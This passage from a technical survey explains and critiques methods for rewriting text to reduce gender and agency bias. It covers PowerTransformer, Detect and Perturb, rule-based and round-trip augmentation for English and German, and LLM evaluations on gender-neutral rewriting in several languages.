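The blanking step comes from Li and colleagues' delete-and-retrieve method, and so does the main training exercise, in which the model restores the original sentence. For an original sentence of $n$ words, the model learns to reduce

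$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}=-\frac{\log q_1+\log q_2+\dots+\log q_n}{n}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives to word $k$ of the original, given the blanked sentence, the agency token and the words before it. During this exercise the token always gives the original sentence's own agency. The model learns which verbs go with which token, and a user can then change the token to get a different verb.

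Ma and colleagues, who built the system, added a second exercise because filling blanks teaches a model to swap verbs and little else. They gave it a blanked sentence from film and television subtitles and trained it to write a paraphrase of that sentence, with the token set to the paraphrase's agency. The loss has the same form, and the total is the sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{para}}$$

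The subtitle data consists of 45,000 pairs, each matching a sentence with a paraphrase rather than a less biased version. The other training data was 10,721 sentences from short everyday stories.

Boosting happens only when the trained model writes. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. PowerTransformer changes the scores first:

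$$P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x,t)=\mathrm{softmax}(\boldsymbol{\ell}_i+\beta A\mathbf{w})$$

Here $y_i$ is the next token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens already written, $x$ the blanked sentence, $t$ the agency token, and $\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$ the logits. $A$ is a table of each verb's agency, and $\mathbf{w}$ selects the column for the target. Together they add $\beta$ only to the logits of verbs with the target agency. Ma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5. Because softmax exponentiates each logit before normalizing, this multiplies those verbs' unnormalized probabilities by $e^5$, or about 148.

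The final probability rises by less, because all the probabilities must still sum to 1. Suppose "ordered" starts at 1% and no other likely word gets a boost. Its weight becomes 148, against 99 for all the other words combined, so its probability rises to 60%. PowerTransformer picks only from the most likely words that together make up 40% of the probability, so it would now choose "ordered" every time. A verb that starts at 0.001% reaches only about 0.15% and would almost certainly stay outside that group. Boosting therefore favors active verbs that already fit the sentence and can't easily introduce ones that don't.

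### How often the rewrites reached the target

In 2020, Ma and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 1,803 story sentences. They compared each rewrite with its source sentence using BERTScore, which uses a language model's word representations to measure how similar two sentences are.

| Version | Target agency reached | BERTScore | Distinct rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training alone | 30% | 0.95 | 54% |
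| Paraphrase training alone, boosted | 42% | 0.90 | 59% |
| Joint training | 77% | 0.96 | 87% |
| Joint training, with a similar verb supplied | 77% | 0.96 | 92% |
| Joint training, boosted (the full system) | 89% | 0.96 | 99% |

Joint training added 47 points and boosting another 12. The larger gain isn't due only to the second loss, because the paraphrase-only model worked from unmasked sentences and never trained on the stories, which were more suitable data. Supplying a verb, as Li and colleagues' retrieval step would, didn't help because the retrieved verb often matched the wrong sense of the original, as in "after the party i faced home".

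Ma and colleagues also compared the full system with two existing methods on test sentences that had to be changed from high agency to low or from low to high. Back-translation translates a sentence into French and back, using a decoder trained on text of the desired style. It reached the target 88% of the time, against 86% for PowerTransformer, but mostly by producing sentences unrelated to the source. It turned "Allie was failing science class" into "do you want me ?", which counted as a success because "want" was labeled positive here. Its average BERTScore was 0.83, against 0.96 for PowerTransformer, and that gap is larger than it looks if unrelated sentences can score 0.83. PPLM steers a model while it writes, much as Detect and Perturb does. It scored 0.95 for similarity but reached the target only 13% of the time, often because it changed little or nothing.

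Human raters, three per pair, also compared pairs of rewrites for 100 test sentences, each rewritten to all three agency levels. They preferred PowerTransformer to both older methods on agency and meaning, though its lead over PPLM on meaning was smaller. They marked 63% of the back-translated sentences as gibberish, compared with 3% to 7% for the other systems. They also preferred the full system to its unboosted version on agency, but preferred the unboosted version on meaning. Boosting evidently loses some meaning, and BERTScore did not reflect this, since both versions had scored 0.96.

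The published examples show what the cost can look like.

| Source sentence | Target | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A friend asked me to watch her two year old child | Lower | A friend *needed* me to watch her two year old child |
| Darla wanted a soft drink | Higher | Darla *ordered* a soft drink |
| Clint paused on the trail | Higher | Clint *walked* on the trail *heading down* |
| After the party I headed home | Lower | After the party I *stayed* home |
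| Allie was failing science class | Higher | Allie was *taking* science class |

The first rewrite is good because the friend still wants a babysitter and only seems less in control. The second changes what happens, since Clint had stopped in the original and is now moving. The rewrite about Allie isn't false, since she has to be taking the class to fail it, but it leaves out that she is failing, which was the point of the sentence. Ma and colleagues allow some change to events, but they also ask for "precise" revisions, and it's hard to call the Allie rewrite precise.

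The blanking step explains much of the problem. Unlike MODULAR's editor, which still receives the suspect word, PowerTransformer's model receives only "Allie was [blank] science class", which doesn't indicate how she was doing. The unboosted version filled the blank with "failing" again, presumably because story characters often fail science class. The version with a supplied verb used "ignoring". The lexicon scored this as positive agency, which is defensible but does little to improve her portrayal.

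### Scoring with the list that steers

The same lexicon is used to label the training sentences, choose what to blank out, boost the replacement verbs and score the result. A system that inserts verbs from the positive list will therefore tend to pass a test that counts those verbs, whether or not readers would see the person as more active.

A test in *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) happens to show how much better a system can do on the measure that guides it. The system proposes word changes one at a time and tends to keep those that improve a combined score. When that score included a count of target verbs from the lexicon, the rewrites reached the target 86% of the time by the lexicon but only 23% by a trained agency classifier. When the classifier guided the rewrites instead, they reached it 69% of the time by the lexicon and 97% by the classifier.

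PowerTransformer did much better on this check, scoring 85% by the lexicon and 77% by the classifier, which was not used to train it. So its success is probably not just an artifact of the scoring. But the check is only partly independent, because the classifier was trained on the same story sentences, with agency labels from the lexicon.

PowerTransformer does less well when people rank its outputs. *To Prefer or to Choose?* (Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2022) presents a successor that controls agency and power together. It finds verbs similar to the original and uses a classifier to judge each one within the sentence, instead of relying on a fixed label. On sentences from film plot summaries, PowerTransformer reached the target agency 54% of the time and the successor 45%, as measured by the lexicon. But six people who ranked the outputs of three systems preferred the successor, which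 had an average rank of 1.67 for agency, where 1 is best, compared with 1.96 for PowerTransformer. The gap was wider for meaning, at 1.69 to 2.15. The successor had an advantage because it was trained on plot summaries, while PowerTransformer was trained on everyday stories.

More recent work also finds word lists unreliable. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, matching words against lists of agentic and communal terms classified 47% of sentences correctly, compared with 92% for a fine-tuned BERT model. In *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers compared 50 pairs of LLM-written bedtime stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son. The difference in agency words within each pair correlated only weakly with the difference the reviewers perceived (0.249, where 1 is perfect), and the uncertainty range included zero. Neither study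 used PowerTransformer's word lists, so the results bear more on the general method than on its lexicon. Errors that would ruin a single rewrite can matter less in an average over many texts, and researchers still use the verb lexicons, including for the war articles in *Framing War Across Languages*.

### Rewriting the women in 767 film scripts

Ma and colleagues mainly demonstrated their method on modern English-language film scripts. Sap and colleagues had already found gender bias in how 772 scripts from the same collection portrayed characters' agency. Each additional standard deviation of high-agency description was associated with about 61% lower odds that a character was a woman.

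The 2020 study used 767 scripts and only the narration, which describes what characters do, not the dialogue. A program inferred gender from first names and from words such as "waitress", and assigned a sentence to a character if it contained the character's name. This gave 16,763 characters, 68% of them men. Men also got more attention individually:

| Average per character | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
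| Passages of narration | 27 | 34 |
| Words | 329 | 435 |
| Verbs | 41 | 54 |

PowerTransformer then rewrote the sentences about women to portray them with higher agency and left the sentences about men unchanged. The rewritten sentences used more active verbs and fewer passive ones.

Ma and colleagues measured the gender gap with a logistic regression that predicts a character's gender from the number of active and passive verbs used for that character, controlling for the number of words, verbs and passages. They standardized the counts, so a count's coefficient is the change in the log-odds that the character is a man when that count rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

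| Verbs | Coefficient in the original scripts | Coefficient after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 1.2 | −62.6 |
| Passive | −0.3 | 8.7 |

The original coefficient of 1.2 multiplies the odds that a character is a man by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. The new coefficient has the opposite sign, so active verbs now predict a woman and passive verbs a man. The rewriting therefore reversed the gap; closing it would have required coefficients near zero.

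The coefficient of −62.6 is too large to take literally. It would divide the odds by about $10^{27}$, and no real difference between groups of film characters is that large. The unit is probably part of the explanation. The reported effect sizes imply that the number of verbs per character has a standard deviation of about 100, so one standard deviation of active verbs is likely to be several dozen. The coefficient therefore describes the effect of gaining that many active verbs without gaining any verbs overall, which could hardly happen when the average woman has only 41 verbs in total. A change of a hundredth of a standard deviation is more realistic, and it would multiply the odds by 0.53.

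Logistic regression also produces huge coefficients when its inputs separate two groups almost perfectly. If the separation is complete, the best coefficient is infinite, and the reported number depends on when the software stops searching. The rewriting may have nearly separated the groups, since it pushed all the women's sentences one way and none of the men's. If so, verbs would predict a character's gender more reliably after debiasing than before. Either way, the change from 1.2 to −62.6 doesn't mean that the reversed gap is 52 times as large as the original.

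The reversal follows from the design, because no step stopped the rewriting once the women's agency matched the men's. Ma and colleagues present the reversal as a success, but they report no human ratings of the rewritten scripts, so it's unclear whether readers would find the women more capable or merely busier. Assigning sentences by name is another problem. In "William follows Sarah", for example, the verb describes William, so strengthening it would add little to Sarah's agency.

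Always raising women's agency also assumes a large gap between men and women, which newer text doesn't always have. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found that under a neutral prompt, 61% of an LLM's sentences about men were agentic, compared with 59% of its sentences about women. Under a prompt designed to produce bias, the figure for women fell to 29% while the figure for men barely changed. Muthukumarana and colleagues found a modest gap across 16 LLMs, whose stories for sons used agency words 8.5% more often than stories for daughters. Rewriting every sentence about a woman to raise her agency might suit the deliberately biased text, but it would badly overcorrect the rest.

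### Detect and Perturb: steering toward an even guess

DEPEN, a system by He and colleagues, tries to produce a sentence from which a classifier can't guess a sensitive attribute, such as whether a reference letter describes a man or a woman. It doesn't push the portrayal in a chosen direction.

The detector is a BERT classifier trained to predict the attribute from single sentences. The system masks the words the classifier attends to most. Cutoffs of 10%, 20% and 30% work about equally well. No one has to write a word list, so the detector can pick up words that people might not think of. In one letter it flagged "lovely" and "popular" along with "her" and "girl".

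BART, a pre-trained transformer, then fills the gaps. He and colleagues had trained it to restore masked sentences, so left to itself it might restore the bias too. To prevent this, they steer it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ntrl}}=-\sum_{a\in C}\frac{1}{|C|}\log p(a\mid\tilde{x})$$

where $C$ is the set of possible values (here "man" and "woman"), $|C|$ is the number of values, and $p(a\mid\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to value $a$ after reading the rewrite $\tilde{x}$. With two values, the loss is 0.69 if the classifier is split 50–50, 1.20 at 90–10 and 2.31 at 99–1. Minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between an even split and the classifier's guess.

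A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to some numbers would raise a loss fastest. Training normally uses gradients to adjust a model's permanent weights. In gradient-based decoding the weights stay fixed, and the system adjusts the decoder's hidden states $\mathbf{h}$, the temporary vectors from which it picks the next word. In simplified form, with a step size $\eta$,

$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}-\eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ntrl}}$$

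After each adjustment, BART runs forward again from the new states to keep the sentence fluent. The two steps alternate until the text is neutral enough. PPLM works the same way but uses the gradient to make one attribute more likely; DEPEN changes the target to the midpoint.

He and colleagues had 29,170 reference letters for applicants to a graduate program at a large US university. They used 22,201 to train the classifiers and tested the system on the other 6,969, trying to hide first gender and then nationality. Because those letters are private, they also used 6,000 public book reviews, 5,000 of them for training, and tried to hide whether the book was a children's book or a mystery. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after rewriting, followed by the rewrite's BLEU score against the source sentence.

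| Version | Gender | Nationality | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentences | 92% / 1.00 | 75% / 1.00 | 76% / 1.00 |
| Fixed replacement rules | 74% / 0.88 | 75% / 1.00 | 73% / 0.97 |
| Masking without steering | 75% / 0.44 | 64% / 0.53 | 68% / 0.37 |
| Steering without masking | 50% / 0.08 | 25% / 0.07 | 54% / 0.25 |
| Both (DEPEN) | 52% / 0.64 | 52% / 0.54 | 59% / 0.37 |

The result for gender is strong, since 52% accuracy is close to chance and the rewrites still share much of their wording with the source. Neither half of the method works alone. Masking without steering turned the "lovely girl" into a "young man", and steering without masking produced sentences unrelated to the letter. He and colleagues say accuracy falls to around 0.5 in every experiment, but this is a weaker result for nationality. With four groups, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the rewrites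 still revealed a good deal about nationality.

They also checked whether the letters remained useful by predicting admission decisions from them. Accuracy barely changed when the system hid gender, falling from 63.2% to 63.0%. But a classifier that was right only 63% of the time to begin with can't show that the rewrites kept everything an admissions committee would want to know.

Some individual edits are very good, such as changing "adorable" to "praiseworthy". But in the same sentence, which began with "Her", the system apparently wrote "Her" again and then extended it to "Heragur's", an invented name, to avoid the pronoun. In a book review, "I didn't really get this one" became "I don't really like this one", which is a different complaint. For nationality, the system replaced "extracurricular" with "social/cultural" because letters for American students mention extracurricular activities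 more often, even though the word also described an ordinary fact about the student. A classifier trained to predict an attribute picks up whatever correlates with it, including much that isn't bias.

Reaching 52% also shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on unedited letters, can't guess the gender. A harder test is to train a new classifier on the edited text. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, using 8,992 letters for a US medical residency program. They converted all explicitly gendered words to the female form, then removed the subtler words that best predicted gender, including "emotional" and "humanitarian". Removing those words lowered the retrained classifiers' accuracy by at most 5.5%. Their top accuracy before that step was 68%, and always guessing "male" would have scored 69%, but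 the classifiers still beat chance on a score that weighs both genders equally. Alexander and colleagues did not rewrite sentences, so DEPEN might do better on this test.

He and colleagues warn that their system could remove meaningful information or subtly change what a sentence says, and they advise against using it as a black box. They suggest that letter writers use it on their own drafts, where the person checking each change knows what the letter was meant to say.

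## Rewriting gendered words and pronouns

DEPEN produced the made-up word "Heragur's" in place of a pronoun that a short set of rules could have replaced. English marks gender in a few pronouns and a modest number of nouns, so researchers can list the words and their replacements in advance. In 2021, Sun et al. and Vanmassenhove et al. each wrote such rules and used them to generate training data for a neural network. This approach works very well in English but less well in languages where articles, adjectives and most nouns for people also carry gender.

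### Rules for English

Even in English, replacing words from a list isn't enough. Verbs sometimes have to change too, as when "she knows" becomes "they know". But in "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" becomes "grow" while "is" stays the same, because its subject is "dream". Some pronouns also have two possible replacements: "her" becomes "their" in "This is her pen" and "them" in "This pen belongs to her".

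Sun and colleagues wrote a program that works in three steps:

1. It replaces every word that has a single neutral counterpart, such as "he" with "they" and "fireman" with "firefighter".
2. A parser, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure, finds the verbs whose subject is "he" or "she", and the program makes them plural.
3. For an ambiguous word like "her", the program writes out each possible sentence and keeps the one to which GPT-2, an early language model, gives the highest probability.

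Vanmassenhove and colleagues instead used a parser to choose between "their" and "them", and an off-the-shelf grammar checker to correct the verbs.

Both teams then ran their rules over real text. Sun and colleagues used 15 million Wikipedia sentences with pronouns of only one gender, a rough way of finding sentences about one person. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used about 2.26 million sentences from Reddit. Each team paired the original sentences with their rule-made versions and trained a transformer on the pairs. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, call this forward augmentation because it starts from real gendered text and generates the neutral version artificially.

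The usual measure of success is word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted in the fewest changes that turn the rewrite into the reference edit, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference edit. For the fireman sentence, the reference edit is "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up", which has 11 words. Leaving the source sentence unchanged gives four errors, or 36%. Fixing everything except "grows" gives one error, or 9%.

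| Test sentences | Unedited | Rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: tweets, Reddit, news, film quotes, jokes | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: film subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: artificial sentences | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The second team's model did better than the rules that produced its training data. For example, the rules turned "He's worked" into "They are worked", but the model mostly got such cases right. These errors were rare, so the model was probably trained on far more correct examples than wrong ones and learned the common pattern.

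Sun and colleagues' model did slightly worse overall than their rule-based program, but nearly half of its mistakes involved spaces, emojis and other symbols that are rare in Wikipedia. The model corrected one verb that the program missed. In "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", the parser failed to connect "dances" with "she", so the program wrote "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark".

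Both of Sun and colleagues' systems made more mistakes on sentences about women. "Her" is harder to resolve than "him", and about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine. The researchers tried to compensate by adding copies of the training sentences with the gender switched.

### Why the rules break down in German

The German word "Leiter" can mean a leader or a ladder. A rule that makes every "Leiter" gender-inclusive would therefore wrongly change the word when it means a ladder. The article doesn't always help, because "der Leiter" is "the leader" as the subject of a sentence but "the ladder" in "auf der Leiter" (on the ladder). To apply the rule correctly, a program has to work out from context whether the word refers to a person.

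Amrhein and colleagues note that an attempt to extend Vanmassenhove and colleagues' approach to Spanish produced a model that couldn't distinguish people from objects. A rule-based German system by Diesner-Mayer and Seidel (2022) does better, but it needs a parser, a database of word forms, and tools for recognizing names and working out which words refer to the same person.

Agreement is also a much bigger problem in Italian. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" (all the senators have been informed). Five of its six words are masculine, including the words for "all", "the" and "informed". The neutral version is "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" (every member of the Senate has received the information). The rewrite needs a new subject and verb, which no list of word replacements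 can supply.

Forward augmentation makes any mistake in the rules more harmful, because the mistake ends up in the text the model learns to write. If the rules give a ladder a gender, the model will learn to do the same.

### Starting from text that is already fair

Amrhein and colleagues reversed the process with backward augmentation. They searched the web for gender-fair text written by people, then used rules to make it biased. The model learned to turn the biased version back into the original, so any mistakes the rules made were in its input, and the text it learned to write came from people.

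This also avoids the problem with "Leiter". Many German writers use a gender star, an asterisk before the feminine ending, so that "Leiter\*in" covers leaders of any gender, and it never means a ladder. A program can therefore safely reduce "Leiter\*in" to "Leiter" without checking the context, and the model learns from the rest of the sentence when to put the ending back. Sentences that need no change make up 30% of the training data, and presumably some of them mention ladders.

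The researchers first tested backward augmentation in English, where they could compare it with the earlier systems. They used 5 million web sentences for each direction and a transformer of the same design. The table gives the WER in percent.

| System | Sentences needing no change | Sun's gendered sentences | Subtitles | Reddit | Artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00 | 10.72 | 14.03 | 10.85 | 8.70 |
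| Vanmassenhove and colleagues' model | – | – | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Sun and colleagues' model | 0.00 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| Forward augmentation, both sets of rules combined | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Backward augmentation | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

On Reddit text, the best model gets about one word in 250 wrong, where one word in nine originally needed changing. Backward augmentation works about as well as forward augmentation, and it might also work in languages where the forward rules are too hard to write.

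In Amrhein and colleagues' evaluation, Vanmassenhove and colleagues' model has a WER of 0.75% on Reddit, compared with 0.02% in its original evaluation. Amrhein and colleagues had removed general grammar corrections from the reference edits, but the model still made such corrections, which counted as errors. When error rates are this low, the choice of which edits belong to the task can affect scores more than differences in system quality.

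The first column covers 500 sentences with no gendered words to replace. Every system tested left them all unchanged. This is an easy version of the test, because a model can pass by checking for words like "she" and "fireman". The test doesn't show whether a model keeps "she" when it should.

### Through English and back

Backward augmentation still requires handwritten rules, and German has too many word forms for the rules to cover them all. Amrhein and colleagues therefore let a translation system introduce the bias. English nouns like "student" rarely show gender, so a German sentence loses its gender-fair form when translated into English. Translating it back requires a gendered form, and in a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences the system used the masculine about 90% of the time. The back-translated sentence becomes the biased half of a training pair.

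Round-trip augmentation works like this:

1. Find a real gender-fair sentence, such as one containing "jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in" (every encounter with a student).
2. Translate it into English, which gives "a student".
3. Translate it back into German, which gives the masculine "einem Schüler".
4. Copy the masculine words into the original sentence and discard the other changes.

Step 4 matters because translation also rephrases the text. In this example, the round trip changed the opening word from "for" to "because" and altered how the two halves of the sentence were connected. Without step 4, the model would learn to make unrelated changes like these.

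The method produced 8.8 million pairs, but singular nouns and feminine source forms were rare. To add singular nouns, the researchers prompted a German language model to write more text containing them. To add feminine source forms, they fine-tuned the translation system to produce a specified gender. It still produced masculine forms 36% of the time when feminine ones were specified, but its output was far more balanced than before.

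They tested the results on 1,200 gendered sentences from German newspapers of the 1990s and 300 that needed no change. The table again gives the WER in percent.

| System | No change needed | All gendered | Masculine | Feminine | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00 | 20.56 | 19.07 | 22.05 | 15.98 | 24.06 |
| Diesner-Mayer and Seidel's rules | 0.17 | 15.01 | 7.81 | 22.22 | 10.39 | 18.55 |
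| Round trip only | 0.13 | 17.95 | 16.13 | 19.76 | 11.04 | 23.22 |
| With step 4 | 0.29 | 16.36 | 13.72 | 18.99 | 8.29 | 22.52 |
| With all additions | 0.17 | 13.18 | 13.33 | 13.03 | 4.67 | 19.69 |

The full model removes about 36% of the original errors, compared with 96% for the best English model on Reddit. It handles plurals fairly well, because German articles and adjectives don't vary by gender in the plural and usually only the noun has to change. It barely improves on the unedited text for singular nouns, which can also require changes to their articles, adjectives and pronouns.

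The model's whole advantage over the rules comes from feminine forms, which the rules don't cover. The rules do much better on masculine forms. The researchers balanced the test between the two, although masculine forms dominate in the newspapers. If these error rates held in ordinary text, the rules would do better whenever more than about 62% of the gendered forms were masculine. But the rules took a great deal of language-specific work, while the round-trip method needs only translation systems and enough gender-fair text to start from.

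### Whether people found the German rewrites fairer

A model that gets 13% of words wrong might still be useful, so Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers to judge its output. The researchers chose six paragraphs from sources such as an insurer's privacy policy, the rules of a card game and a leaflet for a contraceptive pill. Each volunteer saw all six, some in their original form, some rewritten by the model and some rewritten by one of the researchers, without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each paragraph was gender-fair.

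The originals averaged 1.79, the model's versions 2.93 and the human versions 3.98. The gain varied a lot between paragraphs. The leaflet's score rose from 2.18 to 3.71, close to the human version's 4.01. The card game's score rose only from 1.27 to 1.86, while the human version scored 4.03. In the game rules, the model left most of the masculine pronouns in place and wrote "der nächste Spieler\*innen", which combines a singular article with a plural noun.

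The researchers also asked whether people would prefer an error-free text without gender-fair wording to a gender-fair text with errors. About 68% disagreed, and the researchers conclude that users "prefer errors over bias". That describes these participants fairly, but they were recruited through groups that oppose gender discrimination. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter much, since people who dislike gender-fair language needn't use the tool. But the people who read a rewritten text often aren't the ones who chose to rewrite it. The main ratings also measured only fairness, not whether the rewrites kept the meaning.

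### Neutral and fair wording

Amrhein and colleagues distinguish gender-neutral language, which avoids marking gender ("they", "firefighter"), from gender-fair language, which marks all genders ("Leiter\*in"). Usage varies, but in *Glitter*, Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues count neutral rewording as one of three kinds of gender-fair German, along with the gender star and newly invented forms.

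| German wording | Type | Genders covered |
|---|---|---|
| Studenten | Masculine used for everyone | Explicitly, men only |
| Studentinnen und Studenten | Paired forms | Women and men |
| StudentInnen, Student/innen | Combined forms | Women and men |
| Student\*innen, Student:innen, Student\_innen | Star, colon or gap | All |
| Studierende (those studying) | Neutral | None marked |

A star leaves the sentence almost intact, whereas neutral wording can remove any mention of people. Amrhein and colleagues mention replacing "among the villagers" with "in the village", which usually describes the same situation without mentioning the residents. Two successful rewrites of a sentence can therefore share few words, and a WER against a single reference edit would count one of them as largely wrong.

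### When the person is known

The English systems turn every "she" into "they", even when the sentence is about a particular woman. Vanmassenhove and colleagues acknowledged that their rewriter can't change one person's pronouns and leave another's alone, and planned to work on this.

Amrhein and colleagues also defend rewriting references to known people. They included real individuals in their German test, partly to match the English systems and partly because a text's pronouns may be wrong. If a translation system has used "he" for someone whose gender the original didn't state, a rewriter that leaves the pronoun unchanged will preserve the mistake. They consider it less biased to mention all genders than to assume that the input is correct.

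This argument is good for translated text, but weaker when the writer knows the person. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, point out that using a neutral pronoun for someone who has asked for a gendered one may be misgendering, and that trans people often experience it as a slight. Sun and colleagues wanted their work to help people choose their own pronouns, and warned against building systems that infer them. Changing every pronoun to "they" avoids that inference, but it ignores any pronoun the person may have chosen.

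One of the German survey paragraphs shows how messy the results can be. It came from a news article about a non-binary actor that used masculine pronouns throughout. The model changed one "er" (he) to "er\*sie" and left the others. It also changed a 23-year-old "Besucherin" (female visitor) to "Besucher\*in" but kept the gender of a 32-year-old man in the same passage. The human version treated the visitor the same way, so this was the change the researchers wanted, even though it removed the visitor's gender, which the article had stated as a fact.

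A system that rewrites Wikipedia biographies or news reports would therefore need to separate known genders from assumed ones. The Italian benchmark *GFG – Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) includes the phrase "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi", which gives a woman a masculine title. Neutral wording isn't the only repair here, since a feminine title would correct the error and keep her gender.

### Early LLMs and the pronouns they should have left alone

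*GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) is a test built around the difference between known and assumed genders. It contains English translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, whose personal pronouns don't show gender. One translation from Turkish is "Her father left her the car in his will". The Turkish word for "father" shows that he is a man, but nothing in the sentence shows the gender of the person who received the car. The correct neutral version is therefore "Their father left them the car in his will", which keeps "his".

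GPT-4 received the original, its translation, detailed instructions and three worked examples. When gender appeared only in English pronouns, its rewrites exactly matched the reference edit 92% to 99% of the time. When gendered nouns were involved, the rate fell to between 34% and 86%, though some mismatches were acceptable alternatives, such as "Ms." for "Mrs."

The researchers also included sentences in which the original language justified every gendered word, so nothing should change. Asked for a neutral version, GPT-4 left 80% to 88% of these sentences unchanged for three of the languages but only 53% for Persian. A common mistake was to change "his" to "their" in "the man has something under his coat". This is a harder version of the test that the English systems passed easily, because the sentence contains a pronoun that looks as if it should be changed.

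Rarrick and colleagues also compared a cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Sun and colleagues' rules on sentences where only pronouns needed changing.

| Original language | Rules: exact match | Rules: WER | GPT-3.5 Turbo: exact match | GPT-3.5 Turbo: WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.2% | 0.53% | 98.9% | 0.44% |
| Hungarian | 96.1% | 0.53% | 97.0% | 1.20% |
| Finnish | 95.2% | 0.62% | 96.8% | 1.54% |
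| Persian | 94.4% | 0.65% | 97.8% | 1.01% |

With examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo got more sentences entirely right than the rules did, but it got more words wrong in three of the four languages. When the rules failed, they usually missed a word or two, while the LLM sometimes rewrote other parts of the sentence despite an instruction in the prompt not to modify anything else. Without examples, 73 of its 169 errors were changes unrelated to gender.

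Many of those changes were harmless, such as replacing "older than I" with "older than me". But in one sentence where the model was only supposed to change a pronoun, it also dropped "I believe" from a speaker's opinion that someone had been very successful. This turned a personal view into a plain statement, which can introduce epistemological bias as Recasens and colleagues define it.

### Italian, German and newer models

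In 2025, Piergentili and colleagues tested LLMs newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4 on 750 Italian sentences that marked gender unnecessarily. The sentences came from a benchmark presented in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025). They tried four prompts that varied in language and amount of guidance, then had GPT-4o judge whether each rewrite was neutral and used BERTScore to check how much of the original meaning it kept.

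| System | Judged neutral | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74–89% | 0.93–0.96 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 51–57% | 0.88–0.90 |
| Inclusively, built for this task | 39% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 20–26% | 0.96–0.98 |
| Minerva, trained from scratch on Italian | 21–23% | 0.88–0.89 |

GPT-4.1 was clearly the best, and its top result came from a short English prompt, not the detailed guidelines. The high similarity scores near the bottom of the table are misleading, since the small Qwen3 model scored higher than professional writers mainly because it changed so little. The professionals' neutral versions averaged 0.93 because neutral Italian requires different words.

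Training in Italian didn't help much either. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) also found that Minerva mostly kept masculine forms, and that smaller models struggled whether or not they specialized in the language.

Piergentili and colleagues then fine-tuned six smaller models on artificial pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. With all 162,778 pairs, four of the six became more neutral than the much larger Llama model, but they also began adding unrelated content. Some of the training pairs didn't match in meaning, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on only the half with the highest BERTScores. The models then preserved meaning well but neutralized much less, and two did worse than before fine-tuning. Training on the most similar pairs had apparently taught them to copy. The test can't show over-neutralizing because none of its sentences had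 a gender that needed to stay.

The task may be easier with invented endings, such as the schwa in "lə professorə", because a rewriter can change the endings and leave the sentence structure alone. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025), in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, found that small fine-tuned models could rewrite text into direct non-binary Italian well with relatively little data, while prompted models needed examples. But Piergentili and colleagues note that such endings aren't generally accepted in formal Italian, and they banned them in their detailed prompt.

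New pronouns are harder for LLMs in German. *GRUFF* (2026) tests whether models keep using the pronoun a text has given for a person, as a rewriter would need to do to respect people's choices. Average scores with "xier" were 61 and 67 under two systems of neutral articles and nouns, but scores with "en" averaged about 23 under both. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 to 30 points. The models also favored "er" for some occupations and "sie" for others in a pattern that suggested stereotyping.

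Even English isn't entirely solved once the task goes beyond replacing listed words. The fine-tuned model in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) scored 80% in a competition on gender-inclusive English rewriting, placing third among nine teams. An LLM judge, with human checks, scored the removal of gender assumptions, neutral wording and overall quality, so the result isn't comparable with a WER.

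In a separate task on answering sexist statements, they steered a model's internal activations toward inclusive language. Given "Boys are careless", the model wrote that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility", which applies the insult to everyone instead of only to boys.

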